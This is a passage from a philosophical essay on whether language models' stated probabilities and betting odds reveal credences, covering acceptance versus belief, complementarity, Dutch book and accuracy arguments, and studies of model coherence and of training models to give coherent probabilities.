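This would explain the case of the patient with suspected kidney disease, where a model states 60% but refuses a bet at 2:1. Suppose the model's credence is 0.6, and the betting prompt puts it in charge of a clinic's small reserve of points. Like the builder, it plans on the least favourable figure it considers realistic, 0.3. The bet is worth taking only if the probability is above one third, so the model refuses. When asked only for its estimate, it writes 60%. The two responses are consistent, and we don't need to suppose the model dislikes losses.

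The methods that deal with unknown utilities don't separate acceptance from belief. In the lottery comparison, the value of the prize cancels out, but a model that has accepted a probability of 0.3 will still switch at 30 black balls in 100. The experimenter will then record a credence of 0.3, even if the model believes otherwise.

### Do the payoffs connect acceptance to credence?

I think the weakest step in the argument is the claim that nothing in the procedure makes acceptance and credence agree. On Bratman's account, an agent making a decision accepts what it believes by default, unless it has set that belief aside. The builder has a reason to set her belief aside, because running out of money would be much worse for her than having some left over, but an agent that only wants as many points as possible has no such reason.

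If a model chooses its premises to win points, it should choose its credence, for the same reason Mr B had when the experimenter drew the price of his bet at random. An agent in his position with a credence of 0.6 expects to gain 0.18 if it accepts 0.6 as its premise and 0.135, a quarter less, if it accepts 0.3.

This connection fails if the prompt gives the model a reason to accept something else. GPT-5.4 risked a ban if it bet on intuition, so the best premise for its bets was its statistical model's recommendation. A prompt that casts a language model as a cautious treasurer may have a similar effect, but an instruction to maximise expected points should not.

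The connection also fails if the model doesn't care about points, and we have no good reason to assume that it does. But this creates a difficulty for the argument too, because acceptance, as Bratman and Alonso describe it, is sensitive to an agent's ends. If a model ignores the goal in the prompt and becomes cautious only because text about gambling is often cautious, it isn't adopting a premise to achieve anything. This looks more like an effect of wording than acceptance. The argument therefore works only if the model chooses its premises for a purpose other than winning the points on offer. GPT-5.4 may have done so in the football case, but we can't assume that every model offered a bet does.

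People's bets can also reflect what they accept rather than what they believe. A gambler might follow a betting system she doesn't believe in because she has promised herself she would. Her bets would then reveal the system's recommendations. If this possibility were enough to show that bets never measure a model's credences, it would also show that they never measure a person's.

The problem is less serious for people, for two reasons. They usually keep their winnings, which gives them a reason to bet according to their credences. Their beliefs also affect what they do outside the bet, where we can observe them. If the gambler tells her friends that her horse will lose, and makes plans that depend on its losing, we have good evidence that she doesn't share the system's view. In an experiment, a model may give only one reply to one prompt, so the experimenter has to create the other contexts.

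### Can an agent accept a probability?

Another objection is that acceptance is all-or-nothing, whereas odds come in degrees. The lawyer either uses the client's innocence as a premise or doesn't. A model that accepted that a patient had kidney disease should pay almost the full prize for a bet on it, and a model that accepted that the patient didn't have it should pay almost nothing. A price of 0.45 would then seem to require a credence.

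Lennertz answers that a person can accept a proposition about a probability. Amy, for example, accepts that her package is 50% likely to have arrived, which would explain why she takes a bet at even odds or asks a neighbour to check her porch.

Another of his examples is Zelda, who is working out the right tip for a group of five. Her theory of tipping is so complicated that her calculations alternate between $45 and $55. Her parking is about to run out, so she accepts that the tip is $50 and asks everyone for $10, even though she is sure that $50 is wrong. Similarly, a model might have one argument that supports 40% and another that supports 80%. It could settle on 60% in order to answer, while treating neither argument as supporting 60%.

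A probability can also come from a premise accepted as simply true. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the example of a coin that we are 99% sure lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. If we accept that it does, the chance of 12 heads in 12 tosses is at most 0.52¹², or about 1 in 2,560. On that premise, it would be worth risking 1,000 to win 1 by betting that the coin won't land heads all 12 times.

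But the remaining 1% matters. If it is the probability that the coin has two heads, our credence in 12 heads should be about:

0.99 × 0.0004 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0104

The chance of losing is then about 1 in 96, and the bet is terrible. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* likewise concludes that we shouldn't rely on a premise we are only 99% sure of when betting at such long odds.

In general, if an agent accepts a premise a, its bets on p may reflect its credence in p given a, written c(p | a). Its credence in p itself also takes account of the possibility that a is false:

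c(p) = c(p | a) × c(a) + c(p | not-a) × c(not-a)

A model might take for granted that a patient resembles those in a published survey, and bet at odds that match the survey's 12% rate of a disease. If it is only 70% confident of the resemblance, and would give the disease a probability of 40% if the patient did not resemble them, its credence should be 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 20%.

People do something similar when they report an "inside view" probability, which comes from one way of modelling a situation rather than from their considered credence. *What's this probability you're reporting?* objects that such numbers don't clearly correspond to anything well defined, whereas credences have an established use in betting and in combining opinions. We could make the number well defined by treating it as a credence given a premise, but only if we knew the premise. We can't tell from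 a language model's bet at 12% whether it relied on a survey.

If an agent can accept a probability, that answers the objection about degrees, but it may also undermine the argument's conclusion. Lennertz deliberately leaves open whether accepting that p is 50% likely is already a credence of 0.5 in p. One could say that it is, since the accepted probability guides Amy's bets, as credences are traditionally supposed to do. The odds would then measure both acceptance and credence, because here the two would be the same.

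Alternatively, one could say that a credence must be a belief about evidential probability. Amy would then have no credence of 0.5, although she acts as if she had one. Lennertz finds both views workable but suspects there may be a reason to prefer this one, because it is easier to explain why beliefs, unlike acceptances, should be consistent with one another.

I think we should distinguish what a model accepts from what it believes when measuring its credences. We want to know a model's credence largely because we expect it to matter outside the experiment. If we treated GPT-5.4's bet on the football match as its credence, we could infer almost nothing from that credence about how the model would answer if someone simply asked who had won.

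### Is there a belief for acceptance to differ from?

The argument assumes that a model could have one credence and accept something else. Interpretationists might deny this, because they hold that an agent's beliefs are just those that make best sense of its behaviour. If a model bets as if the probability were 0.3, and nothing else it does suggests otherwise, they would see no reason to attribute a hidden credence of 0.6. Interpretationism differs from the mentalist reading that Keeling and Street defend.

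*The Dispositional Account of Credence* gives a related definition based on hypothetical bets. Your credence that a coin landed heads is the number you would give if you took de Finetti's test. To find it, we consider the closest possible situations in which you take the test with the evidence and rationality you actually have. There may be several, but presumably you would answer 0.5 in all of them.

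This definition is plausible for a person's credence about a coin, but every test of a language model needs a prompt, and it is unclear which prompts count as the closest. Suppose that a model is shown the same patient record twice and answers 0.6 when prompted as a medical forecaster and 0.3 when prompted as the clinic's treasurer. The definition doesn't then give the model a single credence in p unless we have a reason to treat one role as more basic than the other. It could do so if the model gave the same answer in both roles.

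Interpretationists can still distinguish belief from acceptance by attributing belief to explain what someone does in many contexts and acceptance to explain the exceptions. Suppose a builder expects moderate costs but plans a project on the premise that costs will be high. Her expectation explains her bets, what she tells her friends, and why she isn't surprised when a job comes in below the highest estimate. The premise explains only her plan, and she has an obvious practical reason for adopting it. This version of the distinction is the easiest to apply to a language model because it doesn't depend on finding the belief inside the model.

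A more radical objection is that a model can't accept anything unless it also has beliefs. Bratman describes acceptance as an adjustment to a background that an agent's beliefs provide. If a language model has no beliefs, it has no background to adjust, and its odds would measure neither its credences nor what it accepts.

Cohen's account avoids this problem, because you can follow a policy of using a premise without feeling that it is true. If models have no feelings, they have no beliefs in Cohen's sense, but they might still accept things. I don't put much weight on this conclusion, because it relies on the link between belief and feeling that Ramsey rejected.

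Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss acceptance, but we can extend their account of belief to it. A model without post-training, which has no beliefs on their account, might build an inaccurate picture of the world because a simpler picture makes the text easier to predict. This resembles using Newton's laws for the water balloon, which works well even though the laws are strictly false. In post-training, human raters may reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant as well as truthful. Different standards could then apply to the states that produce those answers, some closer to those of belief and some to those of acceptance.

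The resemblance is limited, because the person with the water balloon chose Newton's laws for one calculation and can stop using them afterwards. The model's internal states come from training, and it can't replace them when the task changes. GPT-5.4's response about the football score is much closer to acceptance in Bratman's sense. The model adopted a premise because of an instruction, and its own text still contained the claim it had set aside.

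There is some evidence that models distinguish saying something from vouching for it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several sizes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert sincerely, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. The absurdity disappears if the speaker, Robin, is reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment.

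The models mostly agreed. When Robin was reading aloud, the share saying that her words made sense rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 points with it off. For an ordinary sentence that made sense anyway, the increases were only 6 and 15 points. A model that writes "60%" in the role of a forecaster might, like Robin, be producing the words that the situation calls for without asserting that they are true.

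We can recognise what Robin is doing, but it is harder to show that a model does the same. Zheng and colleagues found that how the models chose Robin's words didn't match how they interpreted them. The models' written reasoning suggests they were applying a learned rule about the paradox. In the Qwen models and Haiku, more than 89% of these reasoning texts mentioned Moore by name. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a model keeps track of whether it is vouching for its own numbers.

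### How to tell them apart

An experiment could distinguish acceptance from belief by keeping the evidence about p the same and changing what the probability will be used for. For example, a doctor might ask for the probability that a patient has kidney disease to decide whether to reserve a hospital bed, or a teacher might ask for it to write a quiz. The model's credence should be the same in both cases, but the probability it accepts may be higher for the doctor, because an empty bed is less serious than a patient without one.

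The experimenter should also reword the question and add new evidence. We would expect different results depending on what the number mainly reflects:

| Change to the prompt | Credence | Acceptance | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in different words | About the same | About the same | May change |
| New purpose, same evidence | About the same | Moves in the direction that suits the purpose | May change in any direction |
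| New test result for the patient | Moves with the evidence | Moves, unless the purpose is a reason to ignore the result | May not follow the evidence |

The direction of the change helps distinguish acceptance from an effect of wording. If the number rises when the purpose calls for avoiding missed cases of the disease, and falls when it calls for avoiding treatment of healthy patients, acceptance is a good explanation. If it rises whenever the prompt contains the word "hospital", the prompt's wording is a better explanation.

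It is hard to change the purpose of an estimate without also changing the evidence. Suppose that 10% of patients have kidney disease, and that doctors refer patients with the disease to a kidney specialist six times as often as patients without it. A prompt that begins "You are a kidney specialist" then implies that the patient was referred, which raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 6:9, so a credence should rise from 0.10 to 0.40. To avoid this, the experimenter could give the model the same role throughout, state how the patient was selected, and change only what someone will do with the number.

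The experimenter also has to look at the elicited probability and not just at the model's actions, because an agent with a fixed credence may act quite differently when the consequences of a mistake change. A hospital, for example, should reserve beds for some patients who probably won't need them. Stated probabilities avoid this problem if the model reports them honestly. With bets, the experimenter could use the lottery comparison and keep the prize the same for every purpose.

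A number that stays the same is not conclusive either. The model might rely on the survey's 12% for every purpose because it always accepts that the patient resembles those in the survey. The experimenter could ask separately how likely it is that the survey applies, or tell the model that the survey excluded patients of this age. If the model is unsure whether the survey applies but still bets at exactly 12%, it is probably treating the survey as a premise. A betting quotient that moves towards the weighted average is better evidence of a credence.

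The betting experiments so far provide only indirect evidence. In the study by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, models often bet against their measured beliefs, but usually chose the same side whether they were told to maximise their money or its logarithm. They might have accepted a probability for betting that differed from their credence, but a habit such as preferring "No" would produce the same pattern. Comparing the two goals couldn't separate these explanations, because neither goal gave the models a good reason to accept a probability other than their credence.

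In the best models Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability predicted the other responses almost as well as a latent belief inferred from many of them. This is some evidence that these models don't adopt an unrelated premise for each task. But a model could still accept other premises when a prompt gives it a stronger reason to, as the threat of a ban did for GPT-5.4.

Even if a number does change with the purpose, the model might still have a less precise kind of credence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems reasonable to have no exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range. But a range doesn't determine which bets to take, so Lennertz adopts Sarah Moss's proposal that one must settle on a figure within it to act. He interprets settling on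 a figure as accepting that the probability has that value.

In Moss's example, your mother has to move in with either you or your sister, and you can't tell where she would be happier. On the first day you think she would probably be happier with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next day, with no new evidence, you lean towards your sister's home and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six tickets. Making both trades would have left you with an extra ticket. Moss thinks you could still be rational, because you were undecided all along and just acted on a different probability each day.

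Elga's own bets would make this easier to test. One wins $15 if it doesn't rain tomorrow and loses $10 if it does, and the other wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. For an agent with a precise credence c and linear utility, the expected gains are:

15 − 25c for the bet against rain, and 25c − 10 for the bet on rain

Suppose an agent is offered two bets, one against rain that has positive expected value when its credence in rain is below 0.6, and one on rain that has positive expected value when its credence is above 0.4. If the agent has a single credence, at least one bet is always worth taking. An agent whose credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 could refuse both, by using 0.8 to assess the bet against rain and 0.1 to assess the bet on rain. If a model does this, the figures it accepts will vary, but the limits of that range might still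 reflect what it believes. New evidence of rain should then raise the limits, whereas a new purpose should only change which figure the model picks between them.

Moss thinks that changing the figure they act on usually takes people time and effort, so such a change will rarely lead them to refuse both bets in quick succession. A model that receives the bets in separate conversations doesn't have this difficulty, because the second instance has no record of the figure the first one settled on.

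## Do the probabilities for p and not-p add up, and what does it show if they do not?

An agent whose credences follow the rules of probability can't be 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 50% confident that it won't. The two credences must add up to one, a requirement called complementarity. It follows from two axioms of probability. A proposition that is certain to be true has a probability of 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It is certain that it will either rain or not rain, and it can't do both, so:

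P(p) + P(not-p) = P(p or not-p) = 1

This gives experimenters a convenient test of a language model. They can ask about p and about not-p without knowing whether p is true or how likely it is. Interpreting the result is harder, because a model could have credences that don't add up, or it could produce numbers that add up without having any credences.

### The Dutch book

Suppose an agent prices a bet on p at 0.7 and a bet on not-p at 0.5, and each winning bet pays 1. Buying both costs the agent 1.2. Exactly one bet will win, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.2 whether or not p is true. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. If the prices add up to less than 1, the agent loses by selling both bets instead. For example, an agent that prices them at 0.6 and 0.3 will sell the pair for 0.9 and then have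 to pay out 1, losing 0.1.

Prices that add up to one are safe from this. Let the agent price p at x and not-p at 1 − x, and let it buy a bets on p and b bets on not-p, with negative numbers for sales. Its gain is:

(a − b)(1 − x) if p is true, and −(a − b)x if p is false

These can't both be negative, so no combination of bets on p and not-p guarantees a loss.

The Dutch book argument assumes that the agent will buy and sell at the same price. The logarithmic agent's prices of 0.47 and 0.30 add up to less than one only because it is averse to risk, and it avoids a sure loss because it would not sell at those prices.

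Stated probabilities aren't offers to trade, so a model that writes 70% for p in one chat and 50% for not-p in another doesn't lose anything. We can still calculate how much a bookmaker would win if the model bet at those probabilities, and use that to measure how far they are from coherence, but we need another reason to think incoherent credences are defective.

### The argument from accuracy

The philosopher James Joyce gave such a reason in 1998, and Hofweber and colleagues apply his argument to language models. In this argument, the inaccuracy of a set of credences is its squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score. Joyce showed that if a set of credences breaks the axioms of probability, another set satisfies the axioms and is more accurate whatever the facts are.

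Take credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, and compare them with 0.6 and 0.4:

| Credences in p and not-p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 in both cases. In general, suppose credences of x and y add up to 1 + d. If we subtract d/2 from each, the penalty when p is true changes by:

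(1 − x + d/2)² + (y − d/2)² − (1 − x)² − y² = d(1 − x − y) + d²/2 = −d²/2

The change is the same when p is false. So someone whose credences in p and not-p don't add up to one could have been more accurate without learning anything about p.

No other pair scores better than a coherent pair both when p is true and when p is false. The squared penalty is strictly proper, so an agent with credences of 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p expects any other pair to score worse. The agent couldn't expect this if some other pair scored better in both cases.

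The argument requires no bets, but it requires credences to aim at the truth. It shows only that 0.7 and 0.5 are worse than one particular coherent pair, not worse than all of them. Credences of 0.01 in p and 0.99 in not-p are coherent, but their penalty is 1.96 if p is true.

### A norm for credences

Hofweber and colleagues treat complementarity as a norm of rationality, not as part of the definition of credence. On their view, a model can have credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p, but the mismatch counts against its rationality. They distinguish being irrational in this way from being arational. A toaster is arational because the norms of rationality don't apply to it, so it can't break them.

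Probabilities for p and not-p that don't add up to 1 are compatible with the mentalist view, since two real states of an agent can fail to match. People's probability judgments are often incoherent too, and we don't usually conclude that those people aren't confident of anything. The failure is more troubling for behaviourists. If an agent's betting prices are 0.7 for p and 0.5 for not-p, no probabilities fit them exactly, and the closest, 0.6 and 0.4, miss each price by 0.1. A behaviourist can treat a small gap as approximation, but a large one leaves little for the word "credence" to describe.

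Hofweber and colleagues think that whether the coherence norm applies to a language model depends on how it was trained. A purely pre-trained model learns to predict text whose authors contradict one another. If the text is inconsistent enough, a good predictor could give both p and not-p a probability above 50%, and requiring it to be coherent would conflict with what it was trained to do. The norm makes sense for people because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

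A theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, an unreviewed preprint by Dragonevskiy (2026), shows how such incoherence can arise even if every author in the training data is consistent. Suppose that half the authors affirm p and half deny it, and that their style hints at which they do. Dragonevskiy compares the same claim in two styles, but the reasoning also applies to a question about p and a question about not-p. If 60% of the texts that ask "Is it the case that p?" come from authors who affirm p, and 60% of those that ask "Is it the case that not-p?" come from authors who deny it, a perfect predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for each question. The two probabilities add up to 1.2 even though both predictions are correct, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change the total.

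Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the accuracy argument applies to models trained to be truthful just as it does to people. But these models were first trained to predict contradictory text, so if a model's probabilities for p and not-p don't add up to 1, we can't tell whether it is irrational or is still reproducing what it learned in pre-training. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training a new model on partly artificial text whose consistency they control. They report that in a companion study, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its training text was. They take this mostly as support for the view that rational norms are effective in models, but it also suggests that a model can be incoherent simply because its training text was.

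### Why a sum might differ from one

Even if a model's probabilities for p and not-p should add up to 1, they can fail to do so for reasons other than incoherent credences. Some of these would leave recognisable patterns across many pairs of questions.

A model that overlooks the word "not" will give the same probability x to both questions, so its answers will add up to 2x. The sum will be 1.8 when x is 0.9 and 0.4 when x is 0.2, but 1 when x is 0.5. A model that overstates every probability by 10 points will always produce a sum of 1.2. Random variation in a model's replies will produce some sums above 1 and some below. If each reply varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the sum will have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and averaging many replies will bring the sum close to 1.

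The model might also rely on different premises in the two conversations, or have an imprecise credence. If its credence in p ranges from 12% to 35%, it could answer 35% when asked about p and 88% when asked about not-p. These answers add up to 123%, but both fit the same range, since 88% for not-p corresponds to 12% for p.

Finally, the model might have no credence in p and might just answer each question with a number that often follows similar words. This is hard to distinguish from incoherent credences by the sums alone. But a model that really is 70% confident of p and 50% confident of not-p should also give similar numbers when the experimenter rewords the questions, and should be willing to pay more than 1 in total for the two bets.

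### Negation and the probabilities of sentences

There is good evidence that early language models often completed a sentence the same way with or without "not". *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word. RoBERTa added "school" to both "A teacher is most likely teaching at a …" and the same sentence with "not". On 51 such pairs, RoBERTa gave the same word for both sentences 32 times, and BERT did so 30 times. After further training on question answering, the counts fell to 10 for RoBERTa and 17 for BERT. Both models are much older than current chatbots, so these figures only show that the problem can occur.

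Asher and Bhar also offer a proof that language models must violate complementarity. A model spreads its probability over all the sentences that could come next. "The gate is open" might have a probability of 0.02 and "The gate is not open" 0.01. These probabilities can add up to one only if every other sentence has a probability of zero.

The proof is sound for the probabilities of sentences, but it shows little about credences. It doesn't apply to the formula of Hofweber and colleagues, which includes only replies that assent or dissent. It also doesn't apply to stated probabilities, because a model can still write "70%" when asked about p and "30%" when asked about not-p.

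Asher and Bhar's remedy is to calculate the probability of a negated sentence by subtracting the probability of the positive one from 1. If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.80 as the capital of France, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05, their method gives 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95 to the claims that these cities are not the capital. This removed all the matching completions in their test. It also makes the probabilities for p and not-p always add up to 1, so we can't learn anything from their sum about how the model itself handles p and not-p.

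### Separate chats and a shared chat

A chatbot can do the same subtraction if it sees both questions. To test how much difference this makes, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about future events, either in separate chats or one after another in the same chat, where the model could see its earlier answers. Each model got ten pairs of an event and its negation, ten pairs of questions that described the same event in different words, and ten series of six questions with increasingly demanding thresholds.

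In separate chats, the models broke the relevant rule more than half the time in almost every combination of model and test. Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% probability that it would not. Gemma gave 15% and 80%, and Qwen gave 20% and 90%. Failures were much rarer in a shared chat, where Gemini broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma in one case out of 30.

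Filbry and colleagues count every deviation as a failure, because a bookmaker can turn any gap into a large sure profit by raising the stakes. That is reasonable if we are worried about exploitation, but the size of the gap matters when we are measuring credences. A total of 1.01 would barely affect our estimate of a model's credence, whereas Gemini's answers about Taiwan give two estimates, 0.35 and 0.12.

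A few of the pairs are also not exact opposites. In one pair, the first question asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and the second asks whether he will still hold the post on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both could be no, so a coherent model could give probabilities that add up to less than one. This can't explain Gemini's answers about Taiwan, where the second question only adds "NOT" to the first.

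In the rewording test, Gemini gave a 3% probability to at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when asked whether the death toll would "reach four figures". Some of the failures with p and not-p may therefore come from the change in wording rather than from negation itself. Random variation may also contribute, since Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7. An experimenter could estimate both effects by repeating each question, with and without rewording, and then check whether adding "not" produces a larger discrepancy.

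Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. The results fit this conclusion, but they don't show that the numbers in the shared chat came from a single credence. After writing 35%, Gemini could give a coherent second answer by subtracting that number from 100%, even if the 35% was arbitrary.

If credences belong to an instance of a model, as Smolin and Wilder's distinction allows, asking about p and not-p in separate chats may compare the credences of two instances that reasoned differently. Asking both questions in one chat tests a single instance, but the model can get its second answer by subtracting the first from 1. The experimenter could instead let the model discuss the evidence without giving a number, copy the conversation, and ask about p in one copy and not-p in the other. Both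 answers would then follow from the same reasoning, but neither conversation would contain the other's answer.

### Many events at once

Coherent probabilities must satisfy other relations besides complementarity. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models made incoherent probability judgments in simple problems with two events. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked models' forecasts for several kinds of consistency. They showed that incoherent forecasts can be made more accurate on average whatever the outcomes, as we would expect from the accuracy argument. They also found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate.

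Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test all the relations among a set of events together, by calculating the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee at a model's stated probabilities. A bettor can buy or sell any quantity bᵢ of a bet that costs the stated probability pᵢ and pays 1 if event i occurs. In outcome j the bettor gains:

Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i occurs in that outcome and 0 otherwise. A linear program, which finds the best solution under linear constraints, finds the quantities that maximize the gain in the worst outcome. Doubling every bet would double the gain, so Andrews and Sarkar limit the total quantity of bets, bought or sold, to 1.

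If a model gives p a probability of 0.7 and not-p a probability of 0.5, a bettor's best plan is to sell half a bet on each. The bettor takes in 0.6 and pays out 0.5, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1. Each stated probability is also 0.1 away from its value in the nearest coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4. Andrews and Sarkar show that the same holds for any set of events. If the best plan guarantees a profit of 0.1, then some coherent set of probabilities lies within 0.1 of every stated number, and no coherent set is closer.

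They applied this to 100 cases, each consisting of a stock and a date in the second half of 2025. The model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and had to give probabilities for the next day's return. The return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, which form seven pairs of an event and its negation. The model answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places.

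In one of the worst cases, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a bet on each narrower range and sell a third of a bet on the wider one, for a guaranteed profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011.

Dividing 24, 23 and 49 by 60, the number of past returns in the prompt, also gives exactly these numbers. The model therefore seems to have counted the returns in each range and miscounted by two. If so, the Dutch book results from a counting error and doesn't show that the model had incoherent credences about the stock.

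The 15 models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A bettor could make a profit of 0.199 from a model that gave about 70% to both p and not-p. Rounding to four decimal places produces a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain even the smallest average.

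The Brier scores are close together partly because daily returns are so hard to predict. A forecaster who always gave the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%, roughly their shares under a normal curve, would expect a score of about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. More coherent models were still usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence alone doesn't make a forecast good. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

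More complicated questions produced more incoherence. When GPT-OSS-120B also had to give probabilities for combinations of two stocks' returns, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets whose events were more closely connected logically were still less coherent, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. A model that gets p and not-p right may still fail on harder relations. Such failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks credences, because no one knows an efficient way to check a large set of claims for complete coherence, so we shouldn't expect any person or model to achieve it.

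### What changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar ran each question five times on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their models, and 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Averaging the runs reduced the incoherence only slightly, so random variation is not its main cause in this model. It could still be the main cause in the other 14 models, which answered each question only once.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect and could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Most of the seven remarks tested made the answers significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Neither remark is evidence about the stock, so if the model has a credence that guides its answers, something else affects them too.

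One of the most damaging remarks is harder to interpret. The user said that they knew little about forecasting but that their gut put the probability at around 70%. Because the same remark accompanied every question, one session received a guess of 70% for an event and another received a guess of 70% for its negation. Suppose the model's own estimate of p is x, and it gives the user's guess a weight of w. The two answers then add up to:

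(1 − w)x + 0.7w + (1 − w)(1 − x) + 0.7w = 1 + 0.4w

With a weight of 0.1, the sum is 1.04. The two sessions give conflicting answers because each responds to the guess in its prompt, and those guesses conflict. Here the failure to sum to 1 shows that the prompts contained different evidence, although a sensible model might give such a guess no weight.

Answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how many of the stock's past returns fell in each range, as we would expect if counting errors caused some of the incoherence. They became less coherent when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself and then use its judgment, perhaps because it adjusted its estimates differently in different sessions. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made them less coherent.

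The incoherence almost disappeared when the model gave probabilities for all 14 events in one reply. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced it, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models can be more coherent when they reason across related events. As a measure of credences, this result has the same weakness as Filbry and colleagues' shared chats. A model that sees all the events can choose probabilities for the four ranges and calculate the other ten by addition. If it does, those ten provide no further evidence about its credences.

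### What a pass can show

Separate sessions prevent a model from copying or subtracting its earlier answer, but they don't rule out every other explanation for coherent answers. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stocks were coherent to within about 0.002 on average, but they may not have come from a credence. Frequencies counted from a single list of returns are automatically coherent, because every return either falls in a range or doesn't. A model that counts correctly in each session will therefore give coherent answers, whether or not it has any confidence that past returns are a guide to the next one.

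The questions about politics and conflict are a better test in this respect because the prompts contained no data to count, so the frequent failures in separate chats are more worrying. The two studies tested different models and measured incoherence differently, so we can't compare them directly, but the contrast suggests that coherence in one subject may not carry over to another.

A model's probabilities for p and not-p also add up to 1 if it always answers 50%, or if it gives 100% to every claim it would assert and 0% to its negation. Dragonevskiy measured the coherence of models from their assent probabilities for "yes" and "no" and found this second pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B. Within a single question format, the model's answers were nearly coherent on most relations, but almost all of them were close to 0 or 1. Such a model could assign 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to its negation, and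 the sum would still be 1.

A pass is more informative if the numbers are intermediate, vary with the evidence, and come from separate sessions in which the model can't get the answer by a simple calculation. For example, an experimenter could add a report of troop movements to both questions about Taiwan. If the probability of a blockade rose from 0.20 to 0.35, and that of no blockade fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the two answers would appear to depend on the same estimate. That estimate might still be a premise the model had accepted for the task rather than a credence, since either would make the answers coherent.

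### Training models to pass

Developers could also train a model to be coherent. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, which has the advantage of not requiring correct answers. Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, penalising it when its probabilities for p and not-p didn't add up to one and when it gave the same claim different probabilities in different formats. On new examples, the median guaranteed profit from an event and its negation fell from 0.237 before training to 0.003 afterwards.

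In two of the four runs, however, the model became coherent at the expense of accuracy, which fell to about chance on questions that required a chain of inferences. Dragonevskiy found that the model either moved towards 0.5 on every claim or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked the facts. An experimenter who checked only whether the probabilities for p and not-p summed to 1 would miss both problems.

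Adding a Brier penalty for claims with known answers largely solved this problem. The median profit fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for a model trained only on the factual task. These results come from small models and haven't been peer reviewed, but they show that a developer can make a model pass the test almost perfectly, with or without making it more accurate.

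Training a model to give coherent probabilities makes a pass on this test weaker evidence that the model has a single credence, even when the training works well. Suppose that without such training, a model that answers from a single credence would pass 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't would pass 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has a single credence by 4.5. If training raises these rates to 95% and 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and a failure is more informative than a pass. The same problem affects researchers who use coherence to decide whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief.

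Training might also create what the experimenter is looking for. To satisfy the penalty, a model could learn a rule for negated questions or come to answer both questions from a shared estimate of p. Dragonevskiy's results give some support to the shared estimate. Another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, was far more coherent than a version without this training, even on a form of negation that hadn't appeared in training, with a median profit of 0.005 against 0.126. But the profit was below 0.00001 on the form used in training, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

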